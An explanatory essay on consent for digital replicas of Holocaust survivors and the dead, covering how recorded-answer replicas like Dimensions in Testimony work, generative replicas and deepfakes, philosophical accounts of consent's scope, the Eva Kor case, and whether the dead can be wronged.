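# Consent for digital replicas of survivors and of the dead

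## What a digital replica is and what consent to one involves

A digital replica is a computer-made or computer-driven likeness of a particular real person, in image, voice or conversation. Museums, companies, political groups and families use replicas of people who have died, or soon will, to answer questions and address the public. Whether they may do so depends largely on consent, which can be hard to judge. For example, a Holocaust survivor might agree to spend five days in a studio answering questions on film for a museum, so that schoolchildren can one day put the same questions to the recording. A few years after the survivor dies, the museum wants the likeness to comment on a recent war, or to ask for donations in a sentence the survivor never spoke. It then has to determine whether the survivor's permission covers the new use and, if not, who can extend it.

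What consent to a replica involves depends partly on where the replica's words come from. The best-documented replicas of survivors, meaning people who lived through genocide, persecution or a similar atrocity, belong to Dimensions in Testimony. This is a programme of the USC Shoah Foundation, the testimony archive that Steven Spielberg founded in 1994. The team filmed its first full interview in 2014 with Pinchas Gutter, who was a child in Łódź when the war began and who lost his parents and twin sister at Majdanek. *Human Interactions With Holocaust Survivor AIs* (Gamber, 2025) reports that more than a dozen museums now show such interviews. All of them are recorded-answer replicas, which only play back clips that the person recorded, with software picking the clip to fit the question.

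### How a recorded-answer replica works

The filming is meant to create an illusion of eye contact that will hold up for decades. In *New Dimensions in Testimony*, Traum, Jones and colleagues (2015) describe how they placed two high-end cinema cameras in front of Gutter and a half-circle of cheaper ones around him, six degrees apart, so that later display technology could show him from many angles. The interviewer sat to one side behind a curtain. Gutter saw the interviewer's face only as a reflection in a mirror lined up with the central cameras, so he looked into the lens, and visitors now feel that he is looking at them. He wore identical clothes each day because the software would later jump between clips from different sessions. Papier (2023) writes in *An Interactive Biography of the Survivor or a Survivor's Hologram?* that filming usually takes five days. She also notes that visitors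 see flat video, not the "holograms" reported in the press.

The USC Shoah Foundation asks each interviewee about 1,000 questions and stores every answer as a separate clip. Gutter, as the pilot, answered more. His questions came from historians, museum educators, trauma specialists and people who had heard him speak. After a first round of filming, the team sat volunteers in front of a screen while hidden operators chose the clips by hand, and noted which of the volunteers' questions Gutter had not covered. Then they brought him back to fill the gaps. *Evaluating Spoken Dialogue Processing for Time-Offset Interaction* (Traum, Georgila and colleagues, 2015) reports that the 1,400 clips from the first round could answer fewer than 70 percent of users' questions, and the enlarged set could answer over 95 percent. The replica can draw only on the finished collection, which holds more than 1,700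 responses, or almost 18 hours of video.

When a visitor speaks into the microphone, a speech recogniser turns the question into text. A statistical program called a classifier then ranks the clips. Engineers trained it on thousands of questions, each of which staff had linked by hand to one or more suitable answers. From the words of a new question, it predicts the words a good answer would contain, and it scores each clip by how closely it matches that prediction. The clip with the best score plays if that score clears a set threshold. If that clip has played within the last four turns and another clip also clears the threshold, the other clip plays instead.

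When a match falls below the threshold, the visitor gets a fallback clip, which Gutter also recorded. The first time, he asks the visitor to repeat the question. If the next questions also fail, he says that he doesn't know, then that he cannot answer, then suggests a new topic, and finally tells a story. A lower threshold would have meant fewer fallbacks, but the engineers judged a non-answer better than a wrong one. *New Dimensions in Testimony Demonstration* (Artstein, Gainer and colleagues, 2016) reports that the system gave a fitting direct answer to about 64 percent of questions, a fallback to 20 percent and a wrong clip to 16 percent. Those figures are ten years old. Foundation staff review the logs of visitors' questions and relink the ones that were poorly matched, so people other than the survivor continue to decide which of the survivor's recorded words answer which questions.

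The replicas leave the interviewee's words unchanged. The engineers could have used animation to smooth the joins between clips, but chose a visible half-second dissolve so that every frame would come from the interview. They also kept the long pauses in which Gutter gathered his thoughts. The Foundation promises interviewees and their families that it will not edit, alter or censor any response. The basic design has remained in use since chatbots arrived. *AI-mediated Holocaust survivor testimony and historical consciousness* (Leask and Nally, 2026), a study of the replicas at the Sydney Jewish Museum, still describes software that matches a visitor's question to an answer on film.

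A recorded-answer replica can still put real words to a new use. During testing, someone asked what Gutter would do if he met Hitler. The replica replied with a Yiddish curse, which Gutter translated as "go and bury yourself". He had recorded it in answer to a different question, about what he would say to or ask Hitler. The words and the anger were his, but the software matched them to the new question. This match hardly distorts what he meant, but another could. In *Ethics for a Combined Human-Machine Dialogue Agent*, Artstein and Silver, one a builder of the system and the other a philosopher, argue that a clip counts as the speaker's own act of speaking if the speaker meant to address future users and has some control over the output. Gutter has that control to the extent that the software pairs answers with questions as he would have. When the wrong clip plays, the second condition fails,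 and they compare the result to an honest misunderstanding.

### Generative replicas and deepfakes

A generative replica produces words, voice or images that the person never recorded. *Digital Dybbuks and Virtual Golems* (Kozlovski and Makhortykh, 2025) describes a hypothetical version for Holocaust testimony, in which a language model (a program that composes text by predicting likely next words) answers a visitor's question in the survivor's manner. A synthetic copy of the survivor's voice reads the answer aloud, and AI-generated video moves the face to match. Such a replica could rephrase the testimony for a ten-year-old or answer a question that no interviewer asked.

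A deepfake is a synthetic image, video or audio recording that realistically depicts a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. In a scripted deepfake, a person writes the lines and the software supplies only the face and voice. A generative replica with video in effect produces deepfakes on demand, without anyone reading the lines before it delivers them.

The rows below show the differences using a question from a visitor to the Illinois Holocaust Museum, "What did you eat in the camps?" The first row gives Gutter's actual reply, from the transcript that Traum and colleagues published. The other two are invented to show how the technology would handle the same question.

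| Kind | What the visitor would hear | Which words the person said | Who settles the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded-answer replica | A long clip: "coffee" made from acorns and leaves, soup that was worth something only if the man serving it dipped to the bottom of the vat, a loaf cut into eight or sometimes twelve | All of them, to an interviewer | Gutter, though software picks the clip |
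| Generative replica | A short new reply: breakfast was brown water, the soup was thin, and a day's food came to so many calories | Perhaps none in that form; the calorie figure comes from somewhere else | The language model |
| Scripted deepfake | A finished scene in which the likeness describes the soup and then asks viewers to support a hunger charity | None, unless the scriptwriter copied some | The scriptwriter |

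In the middle row, most of the reply is faithful to what Gutter told his interviewer, but the calorie count did not come from him. This is awkward for a listener because both parts are in the same voice, and nothing indicates which part he didn't say.

A replica that uses only a person's authentic words may still lack that person's permission. *Generative Ghosts* (Morris and Brubaker, 2024) describes "Fredbot", a chatbot that the inventor Ray Kurzweil made of his dead father, Fred. It answers the family's questions only with exact quotations from letters and other papers that Fred left behind, none of which he wrote to answer a chatbot's users. Conversely, a person could understand what a language model does and agree to let a company use one to generate new statements in their name after death. The source of the words still affects how much a person has to agree to.

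### The parts of consent

Kozlovski and Makhortykh borrow their test from the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm, who require informed consent both to creating a replica and to its ongoing use. Either consent can be defective in several ways.

To consent to a replica, a person first needs a fair idea of what it will be and do. Sam Harris, a survivor who was filmed for Dimensions in Testimony, explained that in fifty or a hundred years people would be able to look him in the face and ask a question, and he would give the answer. Gamber quotes him to show why survivors put up with the strain of filming. His remark also describes a recorded-answer replica fairly well, which suggests that he knew what he was agreeing to. It would not describe a generative replica accurately, because the answer would not be one he gave. Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt that anyone can give informed consent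 to a generative replica, since nobody can say in advance what it will output.

Competence is the ability to understand and weigh that information at the time of agreeing. Many remaining survivors are very old, and Kozlovski and Makhortykh worry that they may struggle with the complexities of AI. Age alone doesn't determine whether someone is competent, because competence depends on the decision being made. Someone who can judge whether to give a filmed interview may not understand voice cloning well enough to consent to it.

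Consent must also be voluntary. On the set, interviewees seem to have had real control. The Foundation says they could take breaks or stop the recording, and Artstein and Silver note that Gutter could have declined any question. Pressure can also be internal. Fritzie Fritzshall, whom the Foundation recorded for the Illinois museum, spoke of an obligation to be the voice of those who did not survive. A sense of duty is not coercion, and it would be insulting to discount a survivor's decision because she felt strongly about it. But Kozlovski and Makhortykh reasonably say that someone eager to spread the story may give little thought to the means.

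Consent also has a scope, the set of actions it allows. Permission to film does not include permission to let software choose among the clips, and neither includes permission to synthesise new ones. The setting can matter as much as the technique. A survivor might welcome questions in a museum but object to the same clip in an advertisement, or allow the advertisement only if it quotes the interview. Outreach use, in which a replica attracts or addresses the public, tests these limits. Kozlovski and Makhortykh give the example of a replica of the survivor Eva Kor inviting people to come and hear her speak. Institutions usually set out the scope in a release form, which grants rights to use the recording, but the form may allow more than the recorded person had in mind.

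The last part of consent is withdrawal. The right to stop filming is different from the right to take back clips once a dozen museums have them. Withdrawal is technically simple for a recorded-answer replica, since staff can delete a single clip and leave the rest. Removing one person's testimony from a language model after training is much harder. Kozlovski and Makhortykh also raise a question that engineering can't resolve, which is who, if anyone, may withdraw consent after the person who gave it has died.

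### Consent, proxy authorisation and legal permission

People often confuse a person's own consent, proxy authorisation and legal permission, though each can exist without the others. A person's own consent is their agreement, while alive, to the replica. Proxy authorisation is permission that someone else gives on behalf of a person who cannot give it. For a dead survivor, those who might give it include relatives and the archive that holds the testimony. Legal permission means that the law allows the use, either because no rule forbids it or because whoever holds the relevant rights has agreed. After a death, those rights may belong to the estate, meaning the heirs, executors or companies that hold them.

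An estate can therefore license a replica that the dead person would have hated, and the licence may be legally valid. A survivor may also agree wholeheartedly to a use that still needs a signature from whoever owns the copyright in the film. Knowing who built a replica does little to establish whose consent it has. Morris and Brubaker distinguish "first-party" replicas, which people create of themselves, from "third-party" replicas, which others create, but note that a third party may have the represented person's authorisation, for example through a will. In that case the family or company builds the replica, but the person has consented to it directly, without a proxy.

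### Four situations

An institution can ask a living survivor about a new use of their replica. It can describe the use and show a sample, and the survivor can refuse or later change their mind. Asking is better than relying on a general permission the survivor gave ten years ago. Morris and Brubaker see a related advantage in using a replica before the person dies, because the person can watch how it behaves and correct it.

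If the person consented and has since died, they can no longer change or clarify the permission they gave. Any dispute is then about how to interpret the documents, and perhaps remarks the person made to friends or to the camera.

A refusal is also evidence of what a person wanted, and needs to be read with the same care. Someone who said that no machine should ever speak for them has rejected a replica, but someone who turned down an interview because the filming sounded exhausting has not clearly rejected one made from old footage.

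Most of the dead left no record of whether they would consent to a replica. They include nearly everyone who died before such replicas were conceivable, among them people who died in the Holocaust without ever testifying. Kozlovski and Makhortykh think generative replicas of these victims may one day appear. Artstein and Silver hold that if a person cannot consent, it should at least be clear that they would have. It is hard to see what could make that clear for a murdered child who left no diary.

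The same person can be in more than one of these situations, depending on the use. A survivor who sat for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016 and died in 2019 consented to a recorded-answer replica in museums. The same survivor may have said nothing about a cloned voice reading new sentences, and the institution would then have no record of their wishes for that use.

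## Whether consent given earlier covers later uses

When a museum wants to use a survivor's replica in a new way, the survivor has usually agreed to something already, and the dispute is about whether that agreement covers the new use. Philosophers had written much less about what consent covers than about what it is until *The Scope of Consent* (Dougherty, 2021) addressed the question. The book's proposal and the objections to it can help a museum think through the problem.

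### What fixes the scope of consent

In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, Woodard asks whether a friend who has an owner's permission to stay in a summer house while the owner is away may also bring a dog.

On the mental account, the friend may bring the dog if and only if the owner intends to release the friend from the duty not to. Consent matters, on this view, because it lets people control what others may do to them and their belongings, and they have most control when an act of will is enough. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen accept that a promise doesn't exist until the other person hears it, but they hold that consent is an attitude, which can change what others may do even if the person never communicates it.

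On the successful-communication account, the owner must intend to allow the dog and the friend must understand this. Its defenders point out that an owner who keeps a permission private has no real control over what the friend does.

Dougherty rejects both accounts because both make the owner's intention necessary. In Woodard's illustration, the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while picturing a golden retriever, but the friend has a Labrador. The friend may surely bring the Labrador. This seems true even if the owner meant to exclude Labradors but didn't say so, since the friend could rely only on the words.

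On Dougherty's own account, the scope depends on evidence. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, quotes the central rule, the Due Diligence Principle. X's consent allows Y to do A at a given time when, and only when, all of these conditions hold:

- X has consented and has not since revoked the consent;
- the reliable evidence available at that time sufficiently supports the interpretation that X intends the consent to cover Y's doing A; and
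- the evidence Y would have after making every enquiry that Y has a duty to make also sufficiently supports it.

Evidence about what consent covers is reliable if both parties must reasonably accept that it is relevant. It can include conventions, past dealings and what the person receiving consent knows about the person giving it, and no one source automatically outranks the others. The person receiving consent needs more evidence when a misunderstanding would do more harm. Museum staff would have to consider a survivor's signed form alongside what they told her before filming, what she said on camera and, while she is alive, what she says when they ask her.

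Woodard objects that the principle is very demanding and settles few real disputes. Dougherty stipulates the facts in the thought experiments. In practice, the two sides disagree about which evidence is reasonable and how much is at stake, as a museum and a survivor's daughter easily could.

Ichikawa thinks that Dougherty's principle confuses whether someone has consented with whether the person asking has made sure of it. Suppose someone asks to have friends over in a neighbour's yard, and the neighbour says yes, but a passing train drowns out the answer. On Dougherty's principle, the neighbour has not consented to the gathering, because the evidence falls short. Ichikawa finds it more natural to say that the neighbour did consent, and that the person who asked has a further duty to make sure. On this view, going ahead without checking would be reckless, but it would not violate the neighbour's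 property rights.

The difference matters for archives. Suppose a survivor wrote to a curator in 2017 that the museum could use her clips in advertisements. The letter was misfiled where no reasonable search would have found it, and the museum ran an advertisement anyway. On Dougherty's principle, the advertisement fell outside her consent until somebody found the letter. On Ichikawa's view, she had consented all along, and the museum's fault was not checking. Ichikawa's view seems better because it leaves the decision with the survivor and still lets us criticize a careless museum.

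### One clip and five later uses

An invented case shows where the accounts differ. In 2016 Hanna, a survivor, let a museum film her so that visitors could ask the recording questions. After the curator described the exhibit, Hanna said, "Use it to teach people." She privately decided that the museum could also use the film to raise money, but she never said so. She also never said that she did not want small children to hear how her brother died. She had never heard of voice cloning. Hanna has since died, and the museum has five proposals for using the clip about her brother.

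| Proposed use | Main change | If her intention decides | If successful communication decides | If the evidence decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A teacher plays the clip to nine-year-olds | Audience | Outside her consent: she silently excluded small children | Outside: she never intended it | Probably inside: teaching people normally includes schools |
| The museum cuts the clip into an advertisement for donations | Purpose | Inside | Outside: the curator never learned that she was willing | Unclear: it would help if she had appeared in earlier appeals |
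| Software translates her answer into Spanish, in a clone of her voice | Medium | Depends how general her wish to teach was | Outside: nobody discussed it | Subtitles probably inside, a cloned voice doubtful |
| Her likeness reads a new script | Content | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| A company turns the footage into a generative replica | Content and operator | Outside | Outside | Outside |

The accounts differ only on the modest changes. A museum can therefore turn down the new script and the generative replica without deciding which account is right, at least where the survivor said nothing about synthetic speech.

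The classroom and the advertisement use only Hanna's own words, but cutting a clip can still change how she comes across. *Recommendations for Digitally Recording, Recirculating, and Remixing Holocaust Testimony* (Walden and Marrison, 2023) summarises workshops with archivists, museum staff and scholars. Some participants worried that short clips take control away from the person telling the story. A remark that sounds racist today, for example, may be easier to understand within the full interview. Participants also noted that once an institution posts a clip on social media, it can't control how other people edit and share it. The museum's advertisement may therefore reach an audience the museum did not intend.

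The translation exposes a weakness in the mental account. The cloned voice fits Hanna's intention if she wanted Spanish speakers to understand her, but not if she wanted people to hear her voice as it was. She may never have distinguished these aims, in which case there is no intention to discover. The translation also uses Spanish words she didn't choose, even if they are accurate.

In some cases, there is evidence that a survivor's earlier consent excluded a new script, rather than just not mentioning one. The USC Shoah Foundation promises interviewees that it will not alter their answers. A survivor who agreed after hearing that promise can hardly have agreed to let someone write new ones. De Ruiter (2021) considers protection against manipulation of realistic digital versions of one's face and voice a fundamental moral right, which is a reason to want clear evidence before concluding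 that anyone has waived it.

Young (2026), in *“Hollow Pursuits” and the Right Not to Be Simulated*, uses an example from *Star Trek* to explain what is different about generative replicas. An engineer, Geordi La Forge, has good reason to consult the technical records of a colleague, Leah Brahms. He then has the ship's computer build a simulated Brahms to work with, and becomes attached to it. The real Brahms is angry when she finds out. Young argues that permission to hold information about someone for one purpose does not include permission to build an interactive stand-in from it. The museum may rightly hold hours of Hanna's testimony and still need separate permission to build a conversational replica from it.

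The company's involvement raises a separate problem, because the Due Diligence Principle is about consent that X gives to Y, and Hanna gave hers to the museum. Even if she had agreed to a particular company, it might later replace the language model or pass control to someone else, and visitors could then be talking to a system she never approved. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) object in *Beloved Afterlives* that, because of such changes, a single question about consent "freezes authority at the moment of creation".

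### Agreeing in advance to uses nobody has thought of

Hanna could have tried to prevent these disputes by agreeing to every future use. Medical researchers have long debated a similar arrangement, called broad consent, for biobanks, which store blood and tissue for later studies. Donors agree once to a wide class of future research, usually on condition that an ethics committee reviews new projects. Under specific consent, researchers instead describe each study and ask donors again before the next.

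Defenders of broad consent say that a donor can sensibly decide to trust an institution and its rules without knowing every detail. They add that repeated requests are tiresome and that researchers lose touch with donors who move or die. Critics reply that a donor cannot object to a study she has never heard of, so her signature is evidence that she trusts the researchers, but little evidence of whether she would accept the study.

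In the early 1990s, members of the Havasupai tribe in Arizona gave blood to university researchers for what they understood to be work on diabetes. The consent form covered behavioural and medical disorders in general. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia and the tribe's ancestral migrations, about which the tribe had its own traditional account. Members sued, and in 2010 the university's governing board settled and returned the blood. The form could be read more broadly than the donors had understood it, so whether the consent covered some of the research depends on which account of scope is applied.

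Broad consent is harder to defend for replicas than for blood samples, because researchers can remove a donor's name from a sample, but a replica has to be recognisable. Also, when someone gives permission for all future media, no committee reviews each use unless the institution sets one up. Walden and Marrison recommend that institutions share good practice on "future-proofing consent forms", but also advise Holocaust organisations against absolute rules on reuse. They propose working groups in which staff write guidelines with people who gave testimony, their descendants, filmmakers and ordinary users. Such a group could do the work of an ethics committee if it also reviewed individual proposals.

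### Kozlovski and Makhortykh on Eva Kor

Even if the consent is broad enough, there may be other objections to the use. Kozlovski and Makhortykh assess survivors' replicas with Danaher and Nyholm's Minimally Viable Permissibility Principle. According to the principle, it is permissible to create and use a replica if:

- the person gives informed consent to its creation and ongoing use;
- it achieves at least some minimal good;
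- people who interact with it know what it is;
- those responsible take appropriate steps to reduce harm and risk; and
- there is no reason to think that the situation calls for the real person's presence.

As worded, the five conditions make a replica permissible if it meets them all, but a replica that fails one is not automatically wrong. Kozlovski and Makhortykh still treat informed consent as a requirement.

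Kozlovski and Makhortykh apply the principle to a hypothetical generative replica of a survivor in a museum or classroom. They take seriously the objection that only a real witness can testify, but expect it to become theoretical because people will soon have only recordings and texts to turn to. They think the replica would easily do some minimal good, but they consider that standard too low for genocide survivors and would ask whether the benefits outweigh the risks. Visitors will usually realise that the survivor is not present, but they also need to know which answers come from the testimony and which the system composed. Kozlovski and Makhortykh consider consent and the reduction of harm the hardest conditions to meet.

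Their main example is Eva Kor, who survived Josef Mengele's experiments at Auschwitz with her twin sister Miriam. No one else in their immediate family survived. In 1995 Kor returned to Auschwitz with Hans Münch, a doctor who had worked alongside Mengele, and read a declaration forgiving all Nazis in her own name. Her position remains controversial among survivors. The USC Shoah Foundation interviewed her for Dimensions in Testimony in 2016, and she died in 2019. People can still ask questions online of a replica that plays her recorded answers.

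Kozlovski and Makhortykh describe harms that a more advanced replica could do to Kor's legacy, agency and dignity. It would misrepresent her if it dwelt on her anger and left out forgiveness, and it would turn her into a caricature if it spoke only of forgiveness. It could also apply her beliefs to events where she had not applied them herself. Kor's forgiveness of the Nazis does not show what she would have said about the Rwandan genocide or the war in Ukraine. The most obvious affronts to her dignity would be using the replica in product advertising or neo-Nazi propaganda. In a milder hypothetical case, a museum has the replica say, "Come hear me speak at the museum this Thursday". They concede that Kor might have consented to this kind of outreach, but argue that it could still reduce her to a marionette.

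### Whether consent answers the marionette objection

Kozlovski and Makhortykh allow that Kor might have consented, so their objection cannot simply be that the museum exceeded her permission. They present the invitation as a threat to her dignity. Yet the first remedy they suggest for harms of this kind is proper consent, so they seem to think that consent answers at least part of the objection.

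How far Kor's consent answers the objection that she is being made a puppet depends on what she approved. If she had read this sentence in 2018, changed a word and told the museum to use it after her death, she would have chosen the line herself, much as an actor chooses to read a script, and it would be odd to call her a puppet. If she had only ticked a box marked "outreach" and a marketing officer wrote the sentence in 2026, somebody else would be deciding what she says and when, and she could not refuse. The comparison with a puppet fits this second case, but a more specific consent would have given her control over the words, so to that extent the objection is about the scope of her consent after all.

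Other parts of the objection would remain even if Kor had approved every word. The sentence is false, since Kor will not be speaking on Thursday, and some people might come expecting to meet her. She cannot waive their interest in not being misled. The museum can deal with this by inviting people to hear her recorded testimony and labelling the message as synthetic. Someone who thinks a survivor's face should never deliver marketing copy, even with the survivor's consent, is harder to satisfy. This position is coherent, but it needs an account of what Holocaust testimony is for and why an invitation degrades it. Kozlovski and Makhortykh's comparison with a marionette does not supply one.

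A similar disagreement has arisen over avatars of the dead that therapists use with grieving relatives. *Postmortem avatars in grief therapy* (2026) discusses Fabry's argument that prior consent does not resolve every ethical concern, because the avatar may still misrepresent the person. There may be too little material for an accurate likeness, or a therapist may leave out an abusive parent's hostile language to help the patient forgive. The article's reply is that actors take liberties all the time when they portray dead people, and nobody demands perfect fidelity. That standard is reasonable for a private session under clinical supervision, but harder to justify for a museum's invitation, delivered to strangers by what looks and sounds like Kor herself.

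Kozlovski and Nyholm have since given consent a smaller role in *Ethics of ‘digital duplicates’ or AI simulations of real people*, written with a larger group (Hurshman, Voinea and colleagues, 2026). The group judges replicas by harm and proportionality. It treats permission to use a person's information as one of several supporting values, whose weight varies between settings such as medicine, education and entertainment. On this approach, Kor's consent would count in favour of the invitation but would not be decisive.

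A museum could also reply that many survivors wanted to reach as many people as possible. Stephen Smith, then executive director of the USC Shoah Foundation, said at a 2017 panel that survivors visit classrooms because they want students to start struggling with the past in the context of their own lives (USC Shoah Foundation, *Scholars Consider Ethics, Possibilities, and Critiques of New Dimensions in Testimony*, 2017). Kor also spoke to the public, advocating forgiveness.

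This reply supports some uses much better than others. A survivor's wish to reach more people is a good reason to show the testimony in schools, add subtitles or put it online, but it does not show that the survivor wanted to say new things to those people. Smith was also speaking for the institution that makes the recordings, so survivors' own statements about particular uses would be better evidence.

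### Whether anyone can consent to unpredictable speech

Kor could have approved a script, but nobody can read in advance everything a language model will say. For this reason, Kozlovski and Makhortykh doubt whether consent to generative replicas can be informed. They cite Karpus and Strasser's *Persons and their Digital Replicas* (2025), which does not go that far. Karpus and Strasser mainly ask whether part of a person can continue in a replica. They start from the philosopher Derek Parfit's view that what matters in survival is psychological connection, such as shared memories and beliefs, which comes in degrees.

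Karpus and Strasser compare a chatbot with a book. Readers interpret words that a book's author chose, whereas a chatbot generates words for what the person it replicates might have meant. Some of the interpreting therefore happens before anyone hears the answer, and the person has no control over this. Karpus and Strasser expect replicas to sometimes say things very different from what the person would have said, and recommend that replicas make this clear to users.

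The argument against informed consent needs the stronger premise that a person must know what the replica will say before she can agree to it. This seems too strict. A patient can consent to surgery without knowing which complications will follow, and a politician can appoint a spokesperson without hearing every answer beforehand. Each needs to know what sort of thing might happen, how likely it is and how bad it could be. A surgeon can usually quote complication rates from earlier operations, but a developer would have to test the survivor's own replica to tell her how often it invents details about her life, and a change of model could make that figure useless. A politician can also dismiss a bad spokesperson, while a survivor cannot withdraw her replica after she dies.

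The philosopher Daniel Dennett avoided much of the difficulty by giving limited consent. Strasser and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early large language model, on his writings to create a chatbot called DigiDan. Even experts found it hard to tell its answers from Dennett's own. Dennett could not have known everything DigiDan would write, but the agreement gave no third party access to it and required that it not outlive him. The team deleted it after his death. His case shows that someone can sensibly agree to unpredictable outputs within strict limits. Those limits would defeat the purpose of a museum replica, which is meant to answer strangers after the survivor has died.

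A museum can instead reduce what the survivor has to foresee by restricting the replica's topics, as Kozlovski and Makhortykh suggest. Kor's present replica already plays a fallback clip when it has no suitable answer, and a museum could likewise block a generative replica from discussing Ukraine. This would prevent some of the worst surprises if the filter worked, but the survivor still couldn't foresee how the replica would word its answers on permitted topics.

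Kozlovski and Makhortykh also suggest marking invented speech. The replica could say "She believed" instead of "I believe", or use the first person only for quotations and put a disclaimer before any other statement. For example, it could make clear that Kor had not worked in the Sonderkommando, the prisoners whom the SS forced to work at the gas chambers, before repeating what another witness described. They accept that the third person may make the encounter less immersive. Marking mainly protects visitors from mistaking invention for testimony, and does little for a survivor who did not want a machine to compose statements for her.

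Approving scripts comes closest to ordinary consent, because the survivor can hear each new sentence in her cloned voice and accept or reject it. This works because the replica is then limited to a larger stock of fixed answers and no longer generates sentences she hasn't approved. After she dies, she can't approve any new answers.

### Withdrawal, age and trauma

Under the Due Diligence Principle, a living survivor's consent permits nothing further once she revokes it. Danaher and Nyholm also treat consent as ongoing. They think the person should be able to see the replica and veto it before its release, and to withdraw consent afterwards. Anyone who plans to change its form or use needs her consent again.

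A survivor can object only to a use she knows about, so the institution has to tell her when it plans an advertisement or changes the software. Kozlovski and Makhortykh ask how anyone would enforce a withdrawal once a replica is in use. For a similar reason, Tech Policy Press' *Digital Twins Demand a New Social Contract* proposes combining Danaher and Nyholm's conditions with enforceable legal rights. If others have shared a clip, a museum that agrees to withdraw it can delete only its own copies.

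There is a good reason to ask for consent more than once. Kelley and Blumenthal-Barby (2025), in *Digital Doppelgängers, Grief Bots, and Transformational Challenges*, argue that replicas may change the standards by which people judge them, in ways nobody can know beforehand. If so, a survivor who has watched visitors talk to her replica for a year may judge it differently than she did when she recorded it. Her later opinion would also rest on experience she lacked when she first agreed.

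Dementia can make a survivor's later opinion hard to interpret. A woman who understood the project well at 88 may have dementia at 92. Her earlier consent does not lapse merely because she could no longer give it. But if she sees the replica, becomes distressed and asks staff to turn it off, they may not be able to tell whether she is withdrawing consent or is confused by seeing it. Pausing the replica while they find out would do the museum little harm.

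Safeguards can also burden survivors of trauma. Smith told the 2017 panel that his team had asked whether it was appropriate to put hundreds of disconnected questions to elderly people about the worst time of their lives, what five days of this would do to them, and whether to continue if survivors disliked the medium. Script approval raises the same concern. If Hanna were alive, a museum that consulted her about every new sentence on her brother's death would respect her control over the replica, but it would also make her return to that death again and again, so she might reasonably prefer to set firm limits once.

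Noah Shenker, a scholar on the same panel, noted that visitors tended to ask Gutter's replica about his traumas and difficult experiences. He worried that control over the testimony had moved from the survivor to the user. Smith replied that survivors keep their agency because they want students to relate the past to themselves. That may be true of survivors in general, but a particular survivor could agree to tell her whole life story without expecting visitors to ask repeatedly about its worst moments.

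Walden and Marrison add that trauma can make testimony fragmentary, and that its effects on memory can change over time. Some survivors have recorded their testimony more than once, and each recording was distinct. A survivor who agreed to each recording has not thereby agreed to let a language model blend them into a single account.

Some of these disagreements are about facts that philosophical argument cannot supply. Establishing what Kor, or any other survivor, agreed to requires documents and witnesses. Researchers would have to ask survivors whether most of them would accept a cloned voice to reach Spanish speakers, and run experiments to learn whether visitors understand a disclaimer. Argument has not settled the theory of consent's scope either. Woodard does not always have clear intuitions about the cases Dougherty uses to show that consent can extend beyond what a person intended.

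## Who may decide once the person has died

If Eva Kor's consent does not cover a new use, the museum can no longer ask her. Someone else then has to decide, unless the use needs nobody's permission because the dead no longer have interests that could be harmed, a point on which philosophers disagree.

### Whether anyone can wrong the dead

Epicurus held that death is nothing to us, because once it comes we no longer exist. If only pleasant and painful experiences can make a life go better or worse, nothing a museum does with Kor's replica after her death can make her life go worse.

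The philosophers George Pitcher and Joel Feinberg rejected this conclusion. As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher counts an event as a harm to someone when it goes against one of their more important desires or interests, and people have such desires about what happens after they die. Hauskeller gives the example of someone who strongly wants to be buried, not cremated. On Pitcher's view, relatives who cremate the body anyway harm that person, who will never know. Feinberg argued that not knowing makes no difference. If people in a distant town believe a vile lie about a man, the lie harms him even if he never hears of it. Feinberg saw no reason why the man's death should change this.

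It is hard to say when a person is harmed by something that happens after their death. By then nobody is left to suffer the harm, and a later event cannot change the past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Pitcher's answer, that the harm falls within the person's lifetime. On his view, a woman slandered after her death was worse off while she was alive, because her desire to keep her good name was going to fail. The slander makes this true without causing anything in the past, just as a baby born this year can make a man who died in 1950 a great-grandfather.

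Ernest Partridge disagreed, writing that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". He also argued that thwarting a desire harms people only while they still have it, and the dead no longer have any. Against this kind of objection, Derek Parfit noted that some desires are not conditional on their own persistence. Someone who craves ice cream wants it only for as long as the craving lasts, but a survivor who wants people to remember her murdered brother wants them to do so even after her own desire has ended. David Velleman has a different objection, which is that how well someone is doing now is a fact about the present and so cannot depend on what happens later.

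Partridge thought people could wrong the dead without harming them. He based the duty to keep promises to the dead on the needs of the living, who want others to respect their own wishes after they die. J. S. Taylor goes further and denies that anyone can harm or wrong the dead. On that view, only living people can have a complaint about a replica, such as relatives whom it distresses, visitors whom it misleads, or elderly survivors who see an archive break its promises to someone who has died.

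These are good practical reasons for respecting a survivor's wishes, but they apply only if somebody finds out that those wishes were ignored. Suppose an archivist comes across a dead survivor's only letter refusing a synthetic voice, shreds it and clones her voice for an exhibition. The label says the voice is synthetic, the visitors learn a great deal, and nobody hears about the letter. Most people would still think the archivist had wronged the survivor herself. Pitcher, Feinberg and Partridge can all accept this. Someone who shares Taylor's view has to say that the archivist wronged either nobody or someone living, and neither seems right.

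On Pitcher's account, a replica harms a dead person only by frustrating a desire that person had. Someone who died in 1943 had no desires about chatbots, but may have had broader ones, such as to keep a family quarrel private or to stop strangers from putting words in their mouth. There may therefore still be desires to respect, but somebody has to interpret them.

### Wishes the person recorded

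The person's own instructions should carry the most weight, because following them extends the control she had while alive and doesn't depend on anyone else's account of her. Few people leave instructions, and several proposals would make leaving them easier. In *Governing Ghostbots* (2023), the legal scholars Harbinja, Edwards and McVey propose an enforceable "do not bot me" clause for paper or digital wills. In the *Solicitors Journal*, Jamieson reports a sudden demand for such clauses.

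A will can also permit a replica on conditions. The law firm Hull & Hull, in *“Virtually” Still Immortal* (2025), offers sample wording that authorises a conversational AI limited to content and settings the person approved while alive. The estate's trustee appoints a "Digital Legacy Guardian", who oversees the replica and can switch it off. The replica shuts down automatically five years after the death unless the guardian renews it. Such a clause would suit many survivors because it settles in advance who can end the replica.

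Cunneen, Anand-Finn and colleagues (2025), in *From bones to bytes*, suggest a data-donor card modelled on the organ-donor card. A national register would record each person's choice, and companies that wanted to use a dead person's data would consult it. Cunneen and colleagues also recommend advance directives for data, like those in which patients refuse treatment they may later be unable to discuss. Such a directive could forbid anyone to reconstruct the person digitally.

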